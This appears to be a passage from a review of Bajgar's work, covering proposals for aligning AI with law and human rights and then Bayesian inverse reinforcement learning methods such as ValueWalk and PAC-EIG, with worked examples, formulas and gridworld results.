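Interest in using law to guide how AI systems behave has grown. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on the idea in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. They cite Bajgar and Horenovsky twice, each time in a list with other works, once on the difficulty of building ideas from international law into AI and once on aligning systems with universal human rights as one possible response to unjust national laws. Like Bajgar and Horenovsky, they regard legal compliance as a minimum that other safety methods must supplement.

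Kolt and colleagues also describe how the AI company Anthropic included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the first constitution for its model Claude in 2023, though not in the revised version. Unlike in Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposal, the company chose the principles itself, and no outside court settled what they meant.

The best-known related proposal is *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings should refuse to break a broad set of existing laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. O'Keefe and colleagues are especially concerned with agents that work for governments. They would place legal duties on the agents themselves, whereas Bajgar and Horenovsky place them on manufacturers and operators. A broad set of laws gives an agent more detailed guidance than a short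 list of rights, but laws vary by country and may be unjust.

The two proposals seem to have developed separately. O'Keefe and colleagues trace theirs to posts by Cullen O'Keefe, collected in August 2022, the same month Bajgar and Horenovsky submitted their article. The 2026 workshop report, published by Lawfare, lists works with similar ideas but omits Bajgar and Horenovsky's article. The workshop's participants discussed almost the same method that Bajgar and Horenovsky had published earlier, in which an agent decides whether an action is legal by predicting what a court would do. There is no sign that the later work took the idea from them.

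Some newer criticism also applies to Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposal. In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues warn that automatic compliance resembles perfect enforcement, which people often resent even for laws they support, such as traffic rules. This objection has little force against a ban on killing, but it would matter if the convention grew to cover privacy or offensive speech. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the possibility that AI agents will help to make and enforce the laws that govern them. The commissions Bajgar and Horenovsky propose would rely on AI tools to judge other AI systems, so they would need a way to verify that those tools were trustworthy.

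## Learning human preferences from demonstrations

Bajgar and Horenovsky would use human rights only to limit how an AI system pursues its goal, while Bajgar's doctoral papers are about learning the goal from people. Several of them start from three principles of the computer scientist Stuart Russell: an AI system's only aim should be to fulfil human preferences, it should be uncertain at first about what they are, and human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them.

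Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is one way to apply these principles. The learner infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour, then finds a policy, called the apprentice policy, that does well under that function. This is harder than copying the expert's actions, but a reward function can still rank the options in situations the expert never faced, where copying works poorly.

### From behaviour to beliefs about rewards

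Several reward functions can usually explain the same behaviour, and experts make mistakes. Bayesian IRL deals with both problems by considering many possible reward functions. The learner starts with a probability for each one (the prior), then raises the probability of those that predicted the expert's actions well and lowers the others to get updated probabilities (the posterior).

This requires a model of how rewards lead to actions. Bajgar's papers use a standard one called Boltzmann rationality:

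probability of action a in state s = exp(βQ(s, a)) / (the sum of exp(βQ(s, b)) over all available actions b)

A state is a situation the agent can be in. Q(s, a) is the total reward the expert can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ, such as 0.9. The number β measures how reliably the expert picks better actions. At β = 0 the expert acts at random, and as β grows the expert comes closer to always taking the best action. If β = 2 and two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0, the expert takes the better one with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + 1), about 88%.

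Suppose a cleaning robot starts with a 50% probability that its owner cares about a vase. If the owner cares, walking around the vase has a Q-value of 1 and brushing past it has a Q-value of 0. If not, the values are reversed. After seeing the owner walk around the vase once, the robot should raise the probability to 88%, and after a second time to 98%. If the owner instead brushes past it the second time, the probability returns to 50%.

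### Working backwards from Q-values

Realistic problems have too many possible reward functions for the learner to list. The first Bayesian IRL method, PolicyWalk, instead takes a random walk through them and spends more time on the more probable ones. At each step it has to calculate the Q-values for a new candidate. This takes a lot of computation because the value of an action depends on the best action in the next state, which depends on the states after that, so the method has to solve the whole planning problem again, possibly thousands of times.

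Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the calculation. Their method, ValueWalk, proposes a set of Q-values and works out the rewards from them:

reward of a in s = Q(s, a) − γ × (the expected Q-value of the best action in the next state)

If Q(s, a) is 10, the best action in the next state is worth 8 and γ is 0.9, the reward is 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8, with no planning needed. The simpler calculation also makes it easy to find which small changes to the Q-values would make them more probable, so the walk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which takes long steps without landing on improbable candidates.

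The team also tested PolicyWalk with HMC to separate the effects of the two improvements. The table shows how many seconds each method took per effective sample, a measure that accounts for the similarity between neighbouring steps of the walk. The tests used gridworlds, in which an agent moves between the squares of a grid and each square is a state.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
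|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with HMC | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, HMC alone made PolicyWalk about 13 times faster, and working from Q-values gave a further 24-fold speedup. On the smallest grid, where the team compared the results, PolicyWalk and ValueWalk produced matching posteriors, so the extra speed didn't reduce accuracy.

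The smallest grid also shows why a full posterior is useful. The expert always headed for a corner square that ended the task. The true reward there was 10, but the posterior also allowed mildly negative values, because the expert might have gone there to escape even worse squares. A method that returned a single best guess would have hidden this ambiguity.

Bajgar and colleagues then tried three simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a spacecraft. They compared ValueWalk with AVRIL, a faster Bayesian method that keeps only one estimate of the Q-values. Both came close to the expert's performance with 15 demonstrations, but ValueWalk needed fewer. In the landing task, AVRIL was badly overconfident when it had little data, typically giving the expert's actual choice among four actions a probability of about 1 in 20,000.

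ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours to train on these tasks, compared with one to five minutes for AVRIL. The team acknowledged that this was a significant drawback and suggested using ValueWalk partly as a reference for checking faster methods.

### Choosing which demonstration to request

Demonstrations take up people's time, and dangerous situations may be rare in ordinary behaviour. In active learning, the learner chooses what to ask the expert to demonstrate, using an acquisition function, a formula that scores each possible request by how useful the demonstration is likely to be.

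*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) applied this to whole demonstrations, such as a few minutes in a driving simulator, whereas most earlier methods had collected one action at a time. Dewi Gould, of the Alan Turing Institute, and Jonathon Liu, an independent researcher, worked on both this workshop paper and the longer one that followed. In the acknowledgements, Bajgar thanks FAR.AI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, two research organisations that hosted him as a visitor.

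Their score was expected information gain, the average amount by which an answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty. In the vase example, the robot starts with one bit of uncertainty, the amount in a fair coin toss. Watching the owner pass the vase once would remove about 0.47 bits on average, while watching them in an empty corridor would remove none, since both hypotheses predict the same behaviour there.

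The only earlier method for requesting whole demonstrations, which Sehee Kweon and colleagues published in 2023, instead looked for states where the expert's actions were hardest to predict. This can fail in a simple gridworld where one corner is a "jail" that the agent can never leave. All five actions there have the same result, so a Boltzmann expert chooses each with a probability of 20%, which makes its actions as unpredictable as possible. The method therefore keeps requesting demonstrations that start in the jail, although they provide no information about the expert's reward function. Expected information gain avoids this problem because every candidate reward function implies the same random behaviour in jail, so the score there is zero.

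In the workshop experiments, a whole demonstration also taught the learner more than a single action did, but asking the expert about as many separately chosen states as the demonstration contained taught it even more. Which to request therefore depends on how much of the expert's time each takes. A driver, for example, may find one continuous drive easier than saying what to do in eight unrelated situations.

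### PAC-EIG

Learning as much as possible about rewards isn't always the best way to learn how to act. Once a robot knows that lava is bad enough to avoid, it gains little from finding out exactly how bad it is. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed two scores. Reward-EIG measures information about the reward function, as in the workshop paper, and PAC-EIG measures information about the apprentice policy's mistakes.

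An apprentice policy is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is at most ε. Regret is the gap between the policy's expected reward and the best possible. With ε = δ = 0.1, the learner must assign at least 90% probability to the regret being no more than 0.1. This probability comes from the learner's posterior, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the prior and the model of the expert are.

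Choosing demonstrations for the information they give about the policy's total regret can miss useful ones. Suppose the apprentice takes a safe action worth 0, and one of two other actions is worth 50 and the other −100, but the learner doesn't know which is which. The regret is certainly 50, so there is nothing left to learn about its size, but a demonstration would still be very useful because it could reveal the better action.

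PAC-EIG avoids this problem by comparing the apprentice's action with each alternative separately. In each state, each comparison gets one of three labels:

- "correct" if the alternative is no better than the apprentice's action
- "approximately correct" if it is better by less than ε(1 − γ)
- "not correct" if it is better by at least ε(1 − γ)

The factor 1 − γ accounts for losses adding up over time. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.01. A policy that loses less than 0.01 at every step loses less than 0.01 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.1 in total.

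If E is the full set of labels and τ a possible demonstration, the score for starting in state s is

PAC-EIG(s) = the average of [log p(τ | E, s) − log p(τ | s)]

The first probability is how likely the demonstration would be if the learner knew the labels, and the second is how likely it is given what the learner knows now. The average runs over reward functions drawn from the posterior and the demonstrations an expert with those rewards might give. A high score means the demonstration should help tell good choices from mistakes.

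### Results in three gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues tested the scores in 16 randomly generated versions of each of three kinds of gridworld. The first kind was a 6×6 grid with a jail, a goal worth 100 and three types of obstacle with unknown penalties. Both new methods learned an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 versions, while the method of Kweon and colleagues kept querying the jail.

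The second environment was a 10×10 grid with random rewards and only two possible starting squares, where the learner asked for one action at a time. The best method was a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to squares the apprentice is likely to visit. By step 50 it had reached zero regret and met the PAC standard with ε = δ = 0.1. Plain PAC-EIG did about as well as Reward-EIG and the older ActiveVaR, so the improvement came from the weighting.

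With ActiveVaR, a method Daniel Brown and colleagues published in 2018, the learner asks the expert about the state from which its plausible worst-case loss is greatest. Asking about a different state can reduce expected regret more. Suppose a choice between rewards of +2 and −2 always leads to a second choice between +10 and −10, and the learner doesn't know which option is better in either case. The possible loss is greatest from the first choice, so the learner asks about that one. If the task is equally likely to start at either choice, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the expert's answer reveals the better option, this reduces the expected regret from 10.5 to 9.5. Asking about the second choice would reduce it to 1.

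This weakness didn't matter much in the third environment, an 8×8 grid where the agent could start anywhere. ActiveVaR performed about as well there as the new methods on single-action requests, and Bajgar and colleagues call it a strong option. The experiments therefore support the weighted score when only part of the environment matters, but they don't show that the new methods are better in general.

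### How much the guarantee promises

Unlike ActiveVaR, PAC-EIG has a proof that it will eventually succeed. If no policy meets the PAC standard yet, there must be a state where the apprentice has a real chance of making a serious mistake. An expert would behave differently there depending on whether the apprentice is right, so a demonstration there must provide at least some minimum amount of information. The learner's initial uncertainty about the labels is finite, so it must run out after a limited number of demonstrations.

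For S states and A actions, the expected number is at most

4 ln(3) × A³(A − 1)⁴S² / [δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²]

For example, with 64 states, 4 actions, β = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about 2.4 trillion demonstrations. It is this large partly because the proof allows for a mistake so small that the expert prefers the better action by only 2%. The proof also assumes that every demonstration provides only the minimum information, and it counts the uncertainty about every possible apprentice policy, including those the learner would quickly rule out.

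The 10×10 experiment had different settings (100 states, 5 actions and β = 4), for which the formula gives a bound of about 9 trillion. The weighted method needed at most 50 steps, although the proof covers only the plain version. The bound is therefore useless for planning how many demonstrations to collect, and the team doesn't claim it is tight. It is still valuable because it shows that PAC-EIG can't get stuck as the earlier method did in the jail, and that the worst case grows with the square of the number of states, not exponentially.

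### When the assumptions fail

The proof assumes that the number of states and actions is finite, that the expert follows the Boltzmann formula, and that the learner is given the discount factor, β and a model of how actions change the environment. The gridworld experiments met these conditions by design, using simulated experts that followed the formula, so they provide no evidence about how well the methods would work with people.

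Bajgar's next paper on the subject, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026), addresses the restriction to small environments. The method still works with Q-values, but it replaces the random walk with a neural network that estimates each Q-value, its uncertainty and how the Q-values vary together. The team applied it to the landing task, simulated motorway driving and two Atari games. It was the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. They checked its estimates against ValueWalk on small grids, a use they had suggested for ValueWalk in 2024, and combined it with Reward-EIG for active learning. The PAC guarantee doesn't carry over, because the new method only approximates the posterior and the proof covers only finite environments. The paper lists Bajgar at both Oxford and the Artificial Intelligence Center of the Czech Technical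 University in Prague.

A mistaken model of the expert is a harder problem. Bajgar's supervisor Alessandro Abate had already studied it with Joar Skalse in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They asked what a learner would conclude from unlimited data if its model of the expert were wrong. A wrong β is fairly harmless. An expert with β = 2 and Q-values 1 apart behaves exactly like one with β = 1 and Q-values 2 apart, so a learner that gets β wrong misjudges the size of the rewards but still ranks all policies correctly.

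The PAC guarantee is more sensitive to a wrong β, because ε is measured in units of reward. A learner that assumes β = 2 when the true value is 1 will tend to infer rewards half their true size, so a regret it estimates at 0.1 may really be 0.2.

Skalse and Abate also proved that the learner can still find the best policies when the expert doesn't follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, as long as the expert takes the best action more often than any other in every state. People don't always do this, because they may be wrong about what their actions will achieve. As *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out, a perfect Boltzmann expert would have to know the value of every action exactly and err only in choosing between them. A driver who wrongly believes that an icy road is safe will take it consistently, and a learner that assumes a Boltzmann expert may conclude that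 the driver doesn't mind skidding.

Errors about the discount factor or the way the environment works can do more damage. Skalse and Abate at first expected small errors to have small effects, but in a longer 2024 paper they proved that any such error, however small, leads the learner to a badly wrong conclusion for some reward functions. This is a worst-case result, and a good prior might make those reward functions improbable. But the discount factor is hard to know, and psychological research suggests that people don't discount the future at the constant rate that standard models assume. Skalse and Abate therefore recommend using IRL cautiously and checking the learned rewards carefully.

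Better-chosen demonstrations can solve only part of the problem, because different reward functions may explain an expert's behaviour equally well in one environment. These reward functions may predict different behaviour in another environment, so changing the environment can help the learner tell them apart. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environment's dynamics, for example by changing the weight or friction of the objects a robot handles. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues had noted in their workshop paper that their score could also be used to choose dynamics, but they tested it only on starting states.

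Villin and colleagues first cycle through the available environments and then choose the most informative ones. In their experiments, this method needed as little as a fifth as many demonstrations as competing methods. They also proved that, after the first phase, the learner's maximum regret shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of requests. Like Bajgar's team, they assume that the expert's noise level is known. If the model of the expert is wrong, their bound includes an extra error that more demonstrations cannot remove.
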